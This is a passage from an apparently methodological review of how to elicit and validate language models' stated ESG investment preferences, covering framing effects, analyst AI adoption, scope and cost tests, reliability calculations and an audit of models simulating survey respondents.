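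| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice written immediately | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Advice written after reasoning | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

For three of the four models, behavior matched survey answers less closely when the model reasoned first. Researchers therefore can't assume that reasoning will make a model act more consistently with those answers.

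The scores look low partly because macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Rakshit and colleagues also report an average distance of 0.1685, on a scale from 0 to 1, between GPT-4o's stated values and its immediate advice, which implies that at least 66% of the labels matched exactly. Labelling errors also lower the scores, since the labelling models agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

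Random labels are an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test would check whether GPT-4o's stated values predict GPT-4o's advice better than Gemini's stated values do. If they don't, the match comes from what most models would recommend in that situation.

### The same payoffs in a different setting

Models' choices can depend heavily on how a researcher presents the task. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), tested ten open models with the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses the offer, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

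For some models, however, the offer depended on whether the model was advising Player A or playing as Player A. These are the estimated shares offered to Player B:

| | Advising Player A | Told to take Player A's role | Addressed directly as a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |

Li and Yu told their models to act as portfolio managers, but a model used at an investment firm is more likely to advise one. If the investor question works like this game, a model could accept a sacrifice in the survey but recommend none to a client.

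Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. The trader's payoffs are the same as Player A's, but the two Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. A discount for an institutional buyer differs from a gift to another player, so the change may be reasonable, but generosity in the original game still doesn't predict generosity in a trade. Similarly, a model that supports ES performance in a survey might ignore it when a task describes only prices and orders.

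Giving the models detailed personas had less effect. Differences between the 60 invented personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in offers from Google's Gemma 3, but less than 6% for the six other models in this test.

Cook and colleagues didn't ask the models to state a preference first, so their results show how changeable the choices are but not whether a survey could predict them. Some of the choices may also come from memory. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That reason makes sense in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in the dictator game, where a refusal costs Player A nothing.

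### Whether a preferred outcome changes effort

People often work harder for outcomes they care about. In 2026, researchers tested whether seven models do the same. They first estimated each model's preferences from pairwise choices, then had it write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the model that good work would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its preferences. A panel of three other models judged the writing's quality.

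The prospect of an outcome it preferred didn't reliably improve any model's work on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't help. The models could have done better, because telling them to make a maximum effort improved their writing. Outcomes designed to be harmful, such as funding bioweapons research, made their writing worse.

This is evidence against treating preferences from pairwise choices as goals a model works towards. It is weaker evidence about investment advice, because choosing between two funds takes no extra effort. A model could consistently pick the greener fund and still write equally good reports on both. The models may also have doubted that an essay could save anyone, although they rarely said so in their written reasoning.

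### Analysts who use AI

Li and Yu's own evidence about conduct concerns people who use models. They studied 811 stock analysts at 19 brokerage firms, using 32,516 research reports from 2023 and 2024. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, flagged 105 of the reports (0.3%), which came from 59 analysts. Li and Yu treated an analyst's first flagged report as the moment the analyst adopted AI, and compared 1,629 recommendations from before adoption with 699 from after.

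The table shows the average ESG score of the companies in each group. The scores come from MSCI, a ratings provider, and run from 0 to 10.

| Recommendation | Before | After | Change | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4.17 | 4.52 | +0.35 | 3.49 |
| Sell | 4.34 | 4.45 | +0.11 | 1.30 |
| Upgrade | 4.24 | 4.49 | +0.25 | 2.04 |
| Downgrade | 4.29 | 4.45 | +0.16 | 1.44 |

The increase for buy recommendations is about a quarter of a standard deviation. But scores rose in every group, which could happen if companies' ESG scores were improving generally, so the relevant comparison is between buys and sells. Scores rose 0.24 points more for buys than for sells, with a t-value of about 1.8 if the two changes are independent, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For upgrades versus downgrades, the t-value is only about 0.5. With scores from LSEG, another provider, even the increase for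 buys alone falls short of the threshold (t = 1.71). These tests also treat every recommendation as independent, although all of them come from 59 analysts.

Li and Yu's regression handles the general trend better, because it adjusts for the analyst, the company and the date. It measures how much more favourable a recommendation is than the median of other analysts' ratings, on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). With MSCI scores, the estimated effect of adopting AI is

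$$-0.412 + 0.0788 \times \text{ESG score}$$

The rating falls by about 0.25 points for a company with a very low score of 2.0 and rises by about 0.10 for one with a very high score of 6.5. Li and Yu emphasise that analysts became more optimistic about high-ESG companies, but by this estimate analysts' pessimism about low-ESG companies increased more. With LSEG scores, the two changes are about equal. Only 2.4% of the recommendations in the MSCI regression came after a flagged report. The strength of the evidence is also unclear, because the text gives t-values of 2.61 and 2.94, which correspond to p-values below 0.01, while the table gives p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

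Even if the association is real, AI may not have caused it. An analyst might start using AI when their brokerage introduces a standard ESG section, assigns them new companies or hires a junior colleague to draft reports. Any of these could also change the recommendations. The regression controls for fixed differences between analysts, but not for changes in an analyst's job that coincide with adoption.

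Detection errors create another problem. Li and Yu chose Pangram partly because it stays accurate when limited to a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 163 of 32,516 human-written reports, more than the 105 it did flag. The actual false-positive rate must be lower, but many of the flagged reports could still have been written by humans. If the detector misclassifies formulaic ESG passages as machine-written, it would flag analysts who were already writing more about ESG.

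Pangram also can't detect AI use when an analyst uses a model to read filings or test an argument but writes the report unaided. Some analysts in the comparison group were probably using AI too, and some of the 59 may have started long before their first flagged report. If these errors were random, they would make a real effect look smaller. If detection depends on how much an analyst writes about ESG, the bias could make the effect look either larger or smaller.

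About 70% of the flagged reports mentioned ESG or sustainability, compared with 35.5% of the others, and they contained 4.4 sentences on the subject, compared with 1.3. The extra text doesn't necessarily reflect a different judgement, because a model can add a paragraph on emissions to a report whose rating the analyst has already decided. Evidence about judgement has to come from the recommendations, and that evidence is weaker.

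The study also doesn't link the analysts' behaviour to any model's survey answers. Li and Yu don't know which models the analysts used, and some of the models in their survey, such as GPT-5, came out after the last report. A test of prediction would compare analysts who used models that gave different survey answers. If the weight GPT-4 Turbo gives ES performance in its answers influences its users, they should rate high-ESG companies more favourably than users of a model that gives it less weight do.

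Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 would help to test whether AI makes analysts favour high-ESG companies, because it changed access to AI for reasons unrelated to ESG. Li and Yu cite research showing that Italian analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts after the ban began. If AI also makes analysts favour high-ESG companies, that tendency should have weakened among Italian analysts during the ban and returned when it ended.

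## How can an elicitation be validated before anyone relies on it?

Economists had to check people's answers about trade-offs long before anyone asked language models such questions. Two experiments with Dutch investors are especially relevant to ESG surveys because real money depended on the answers in both.

### Lessons from surveys of people

For *Sustainability Preferences*, Bauer, Dong and Jiao surveyed 287 clients of the fund provider Meesman in the summer of 2023. Meesman clients also took part in their choice experiment. The survey measured beliefs about ESG returns in three ways. The simplest was a rating scale from "much lower" to "much higher", with nothing at stake. On this scale, 51.2% expected ESG funds to do worse than conventional funds and 28.5% expected them to do better.

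The second method, choice matching, adds an incentive to the same kind of scale. Clients also predicted how other people would answer, and could earn money for the accuracy of their own prediction and for the average accuracy of everyone who had picked the same answer. Clients can expect to earn more by answering honestly if they believe that people who share their opinion also think like them. With this incentive, 44.1% expected ESG funds to do better and 36.5% expected them to do worse.

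In the third method, clients chose between two bets, one that paid €50 if a fund's return in a particular year was above a given level and one that paid €50 if it was below. Moving the level over five rounds located the middle of each client's expectations. Clients who knew that the fund had the highest ESG rating expected a return of 7.7% on average, while clients who saw the same fund without the rating expected 4.4%.

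Finally, each client divided €400 between a sustainable fund and a more conventional one, knowing that a lottery winner would receive the investment. Beliefs from both incentivised methods predicted this choice (p = 0.04 for choice matching and 0.07 for the bets), but beliefs from the rating scale did not. Bauer and colleagues suspect that people understate ESG returns when nothing is at stake, because this makes their own green investments look less selfish.

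The advantage of incentives is less certain than this suggests. A one-step increase on the scale was associated with €31 more in the sustainable fund under choice matching (standard error €15) and €14 more under the ordinary rating scale (standard error €9). If the two estimates are independent, the gap of about €18 is no larger than its standard error. Bauer and colleagues also note that the methods differed in more than incentives, including how long people spent on them. The part of the experiment that applies to models is the final step, in which the researchers compared stated beliefs with a decision.

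Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) ran a scope test in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, checking whether willingness to pay rises when more of the good is on offer. Their main analysis covered 196 experienced private investors, who chose between a conventional fund and a fund with the same financial prospects that also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. After each choice, the researchers changed the funds' fees to find the most the investor would pay for the reduction. They then made a real €1,000 investment for ten of the participants, on the terms each had accepted.

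Investors whose fund saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide would pay €42.49 on average, and those whose fund saved five tonnes would pay €48.78. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.36). The investors therefore failed the scope test even though money was at stake. Afterwards, 95% could recall the exact tonnage, so they hadn't overlooked the amounts.

When Heeb and colleagues varied the funds' past returns instead of their emissions, a tenfold larger advantage raised willingness to pay from €12.82 to €121.22, so their method could detect sensitivity to the size of a benefit. Researchers testing a model should include a similar control. If the model's answers change with returns but not with emissions, the procedure is probably working and the model is insensitive to the size of the emissions benefit.

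Investors were also more sensitive to the amount of impact when they saw two amounts together. When they compared two sustainable funds, one with ten times the impact of the other, they were willing to pay 28% more for the higher-impact fund. A scope test is therefore stricter when each respondent sees only one amount, which for a model means presenting each amount in a separate session.

Johnston et al.'s *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* includes two minimum conditions for surveys that put a price on public goods, and describes them as basic axioms of choice. The share of people willing to pay should not rise with the cost, and willingness to pay should not fall as the quantity or quality of the good increases, unless people already have as much as they want. Researchers can check both conditions without knowing the correct price. Johnston et al. also recommend reporting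 a simple analysis alongside any complex one. A study of models could do this by publishing the share of acceptances at each cost next to the fitted trade-off rate.

Older guidelines for such surveys also recommend choosing the design that gives the lower willingness to pay when two seem equally good. They advise researchers to offer a "no answer" option, remind people what else the money could buy, and ask voters to explain their votes. A model's explanation can expose a misunderstanding of the question, though it may not reveal what caused the answer.

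### What could replace money?

Johnston et al. think the most promising way to get truthful answers is a survey with real consequences and a binding payment. A model never pays, so Alexander and Kling turn the economists' concerns about incentives into questions researchers can test. These include whether a model answers differently when it believes the stakes are real, and whether the question rewards telling users what they want to hear.

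To test whether a model answers differently when it expects its decision to be carried out, a researcher could add a sentence such as "The investment committee will carry out your decision this afternoon." If the model then accepts smaller losses, its ordinary survey answers are a poor guide to advice that people will act on. If its answers don't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have believed the sentence.

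Promising a model an outcome it seems to want, such as a donation to a favoured cause, is unlikely to make its answers more truthful. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found, in the experiment described earlier, that offering preferred outcomes didn't improve models' writing. The experiment didn't measure honesty, but it gives no reason to expect that such offers would improve it. A developer could reward certain answers during training, but this would change the preferences the researcher was trying to measure.

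In the experiments on people, money encouraged careful answers and tied each answer to a decision. With a model, an instruction can provide some of that encouragement. To tie the model's answers to decisions, a researcher can have it make the decision in the software where it will work and compare that decision with its survey answer.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. They use as an example the claim that a model would accept a lower return to make a company safer for its workers.

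| Test | Purpose | Procedure | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Decide what the answers should show | Write down the model version, role, intended use and pass marks before collecting answers | No possible answer would count against the claim |
| 2. Units | Check that the model understands the cost | Ask for conversions, then pose the same choice in basis points, percentages and dollars | The model accepts a loss of 50 basis points but refuses 0.5% |
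| 3. Wording and options | Separate the model's lean from effects of the questionnaire | Combine several wordings with several answer formats and orders | Equivalent versions give opposite results |
| 4. Cost | Check that the price matters | Offer the same improvement at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 basis points in separate sessions | Acceptance stays flat or rises with the cost |
| 5. Benefit | Check that the size of the improvement matters | Offer fewer accidents at one factory, or at that factory and nine others | The model accepts no larger loss for ten factories than for one |
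| 6. Beliefs | Prevent optimism about returns from looking like a preference | State each option's return, risk and benefit, then ask the model to repeat them | The model expects the safer company to earn more despite the stated returns |
| 7. Recovery | Check that the method can find a known trade-off rate | Assign the model a rate and run the whole procedure | The estimate is far from the assigned rate |
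| 8. Second method | Check that the result doesn't depend on one instrument | Compare choices with an open question about the largest acceptable loss | The two methods give clearly different amounts |
| 9. New decisions | Check that the answers predict something useful | Forecast decisions that played no part in the analysis | A forecast that ignores the survey does just as well |
| 10. Updates | Find out whether the result still holds | Repeat a fixed set of questions whenever the model or its settings change | The answers move by more than their ordinary variation |

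Setting pass marks in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a standard to fit the results. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, required at least 95% agreement between repeated answers and rank correlations above 0.80 between runs and between wordings. All eight models passed the tests of repeated answers and repeated runs, although temperature 0 made agreement between repeated answers easy to achieve. The four larger models also passed the wording test, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

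When the prompts asked for recommendations for a general audience instead, the correlation with the models' original rankings fell to about 0.3. The models' preferences were stable across similar wordings but predicted their recommendations poorly. A survey used to support claims about which funds a model will recommend should therefore ask for recommendations.

In Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey, the models were advising a household, so failing the cost or benefit test meant giving bad advice, not just having unusual preferences. For a household with an income of $75,000 and a tax of $3,000 a year, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted for the policy and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. GPT-4o mini voted for it 87% of the time, failing the cost test almost as badly as Claude Haiku 4.5.

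The survey tested in two ways whether models value a larger benefit more. One test compared a policy with another that achieved everything the first did and more. The models valued the better policy less only once, and the difference was within the noise. The other test extended the improvement from the household's own watershed to a region about 25 times larger that included it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improving the larger region less in five of eight comparisons. Because a model can pass one scope test and fail another, an ESG survey should vary both the size of an improvement and the number of places it reaches.

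Passing these tests doesn't make the amounts correct. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's average valuation was about four times that of the people in the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was about six times. A model could also pass without weighing the policies, by using a rule of thumb such as starting with a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance.

The test of beliefs has to cover benefits as well as returns. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) reports that the median retail investor expects a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert estimates 2%, and the experts' most common answer is zero. A model that has learned retail investors' optimism could therefore appear to care more about the climate than one that has learned the experts' estimates.

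The recovery test has two stages, and the first doesn't need a language model. A researcher writes a program that chooses between funds according to a known trade-off rate plus random error, then checks whether the analysis recovers that rate. *From Weights to Words* (2026) used this approach for moral dilemmas and films, with 50 simulated participants with known preference weights in each condition.

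The second stage checks whether the prompt and the model work together. The researcher tells the model that a client will give up at most 5 basis points a year to halve accidents, runs the full set of choices, and repeats this with limits of 15 and 40. Estimates close to 5, 15 and 40 would show that the procedure can distinguish these rates. Estimates of 12, 15 and 18 would mean that it pulls estimates towards the middle, so two models with very different defaults could look almost alike. Some choices should state the cost in dollars so that the model can't succeed just by comparing two numbers. Passing this test shows that the procedure can find an assigned rate, but the model may still have no stable rate of its own.

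The test on new decisions should include choices near the estimated limit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fitted a formula to each participant's answers to about 40 questions on average, then tested it on ten new random questions. The formula was highly accurate when it rated one option much better than the other, so a test made up mostly of such easy cases would make a survey look more useful than it is.

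The new decisions should also resemble the ones the elicitation is meant to predict. Zhou and Ackerman's estimates predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes, but those preferences had no reliable effect on the models' work. For an ESG survey, predicting which companies a model will flag or which funds it will recommend is a stronger test than predicting more survey answers.

### How much of the variation comes from the model?

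Two models' scores can differ because of the models themselves, the question wordings, the answer formats or random sampling. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by testing every model several times on every combination of wording and format. They then choose how many wordings, formats and samples they need to make the comparison reliable enough.

In an invented example, each answer receives a score from 0 (accepts no loss) to 1 (accepts the largest loss on offer). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the scores have four sources of it:

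- $\sigma_M^2 = 0.04$ is the variance between models' average scores over all wordings and formats of this kind. It is what the researcher wants to measure.
- $\sigma_W^2 = 0.03$ is the variance from wordings that affect some models differently from others.
- $\sigma_F^2 = 0.02$ is the same for answer formats.
- $\sigma_S^2 = 0.01$ is the variance between samples, meaning repeated answers from one model to exactly the same prompt.

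If $n_W$ is the number of wordings, $n_F$ the number of formats and $n_S$ the number of samples for each combination, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_W^2}{n_W} + \dfrac{\sigma_F^2}{n_F} + \dfrac{\sigma_S^2}{n_W n_F n_S}}$$

This is the share of the variance in the models' measured scores that comes from the models. Hung interprets a similar coefficient as the proportion that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. The formula leaves out effects that appear only when a particular wording meets a particular format. It gives these results:

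| Wordings | Formats | Samples per combination | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 400 | 0.83 |

With one wording and one format, 100 answers are hardly more reliable than one, and even an unlimited number would leave the reliability at 0.44. Forty answers to forty different prompts are far more reliable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against relying on repeats of a fixed prompt when models grade text.

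The variances also show where further effort would help, a calculation that *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) calls a decision study. In the last design, formats contribute 0.005 to the error and wordings 0.003, so doubling the number of formats would raise the reliability to 0.88, compared with 0.86 for doubling the number of wordings.

A survey can be reliable for ranking models but less reliable for estimating how much return each would give up. If a wording raises every model's score by 0.1, the ranking stays the same but all the scores are too high. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes these as relative and absolute reliability. If such shared shifts added a variance of 0.02 between wordings, absolute reliability would be 0.36 with one wording, one format and 100 samples, and 0.80 with the largest design.

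Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the variance between models were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the largest design's relative reliability would fall from 0.83 to 0.55, although the survey would measure each model just as precisely. Researchers should therefore also publish the standard error of a model's score, which is about 0.09 in the largest design and 0.22 for 100 answers to one prompt.

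Estimating the variances takes many models. With only twelve, an estimated variance of 0.04 between models has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.12, even if the scores are normally distributed and contain no measurement error. A reliability figure calculated from so few models is therefore uncertain too.

### An audit of models as survey respondents

Stable scores are not enough to validate a model that has to stand in for people. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and changes at work. The models answered as each of 100 of these employees, using profiles that included age, education and position. The study tested 47 models that write text and 14 decision models, which instead return a probability for each answer option.

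The audit gave each set of answers a Psychometric Similarity Score:

$$\text{PSS} = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G$$

Each component scores how closely the model's answers match people's, from 0 to 1. $D$ compares the distribution of answers to each question, $C$ compares the correlations between questions, and $R$ compares how consistently the answers on one scale go together. $M$ compares the estimated effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. $G$ compares the direction and size of differences between groups, such as managers and other staff.

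| Source of answers | PSS |
|---|---|
| Statistical model fitted to all 263 employees | 0.927 |
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.886 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3, the best text-writing model | 0.813 |
| Median text-writing model | 0.695 |
| Jev 1.13, the best decision model with the default rounding | 0.681 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, the lowest text-writing model | 0.510 |
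| Random draws from people's answers to each question | 0.430 |

The statistical model is a Gaussian copula, which reproduces how often people gave each answer and how their answers were correlated. No language model scored higher than the version fitted to other employees, so anyone who has survey data from a similar group can probably do as well without a language model.

The total score can't show that a model is as good as a human sample. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used only the 100 employees as the reference, a second group of 100 real people scored 0.79 on average, and eight text-writing models scored higher. At this sample size, some components of the score vary so much between groups of people that a model can beat a human sample. The distribution of answers was a clearer test. The second group scored 0.99 on it, and no language model exceeded 0.90.

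Some of the errors would mislead a researcher who used the answers. People chose the ends of the scales 27% of the time, compared with 3% for the median text-writing model. The audit checked seven indirect effects that were absent from the employees' answers. The median text-writing model's answers showed two of them, and GPT-5.4 mini's showed six. Microsoft-Decision-1 rated "I usually resist new ideas" 3.86 out of 5 on average, whereas the employees rated it 1.86, which suggests the model misread negative statements as positive ones.

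In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than the noise, and none scored higher by that much. The size of some declines is doubtful. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.74 for version 4.8 to 0.61 for version 5.5, but the drop was only 0.02 when $M$, the noisiest component, was excluded. OpenAI's decline of 0.10 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol was the same with or without $M$.

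Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that decision models can give a cheap first estimate of how a population will answer each question, but that neither kind of model can replace people in research on how answers relate to one another. No model predicted an individual's answers better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. This may be partly because the profiles given to the models contained too little relevant information, since even a regression fitted to real answers improved the forecasts by only 1% when it used the same profiles.

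The audit covers one survey in one country and has no questions about investing, so its scores don't apply directly to simulated fund managers. Its recommendations transfer more easily. Someone simulating investors should include a question with an obvious answer to catch reversed scales, publish each component score alongside the total, compare the results with a second human sample of the same size, and validate each model version separately.

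### Do human standards fit models?

One objection is that psychologists and economists designed these standards for people. A person answers from experience of living on a limited budget, while a model can answer as thousands of different people and faces no consequences for its answers. Correlations between survey answers normally reflect differences between people. Repeated runs of one model lack those differences, so correlations between its answers may mean very little.

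Some standards for validating human surveys transfer poorly to language models. Asking a model the same question twice at temperature 0 is a poor version of retesting a person, and no payment makes its answers binding. The cost and benefit tests still apply, because they check whether a model's answers respond to facts that should matter. They don't assume that the model has experiences or an inner life, since an adviser that recommends a policy at any price is unreliable whether or not it has preferences.

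A second worry is that the tests may be described in models' training data. A model trained on economics papers could lower demand as prices rise only because the papers describe that as the expected result. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of their water-quality scale to make recall less likely, but acknowledge that this doesn't remove the risk. Asking about unfamiliar improvements and placing decisions inside a working task would make memorised answers less useful.

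Whether human behaviour is the right standard depends on what the model is claimed to do. The investors in Heeb and colleagues' experiment paid about the same to save half a tonne of emissions as to save five. A model that simulates those investors accurately should do the same, but a model that advises a client who wants to reduce emissions should take the difference into account.

### How much evidence each use requires

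A claim that only describes a model's outputs needs the least validation. A researcher who reports that a particular version chose "1 to 10 basis points" in 99 of 100 runs needs to publish the full prompt, the settings and the date. The claim can be true even if rewording the prompt would change the answer, as long as the researcher doesn't call the result the model's values.

A researcher comparing models needs to test them with several wordings and formats and divide the variance as above. The researcher should also hold the models' beliefs about returns constant and check the ranking with a second method. Otherwise, a firm that wants the model with the weakest ESG lean could choose the one that reacts least to a particular phrase.

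To validate a simulation of investors, a researcher needs answers from real investors in the same period, including some that weren't used to design the prompts. The simulation should reproduce the range of opinions and the correlations between answers, as well as the averages. It should also beat a simple forecast based on existing survey data, since otherwise the language model adds nothing.

Delegating decisions to a model requires the strongest evidence, and the recovery test then matters more than the model's default. A firm can decide for itself how much return its clients will give up for a specified improvement, for example 10 basis points. It should then test the model on realistic cases with the actual tools and instructions, including some that emphasise quarterly profits. The model should accept a loss of 8 basis points for that improvement and refuse a loss of 12, however the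 case is framed. The firm should rerun the same cases on each update before the new version handles any client's money.
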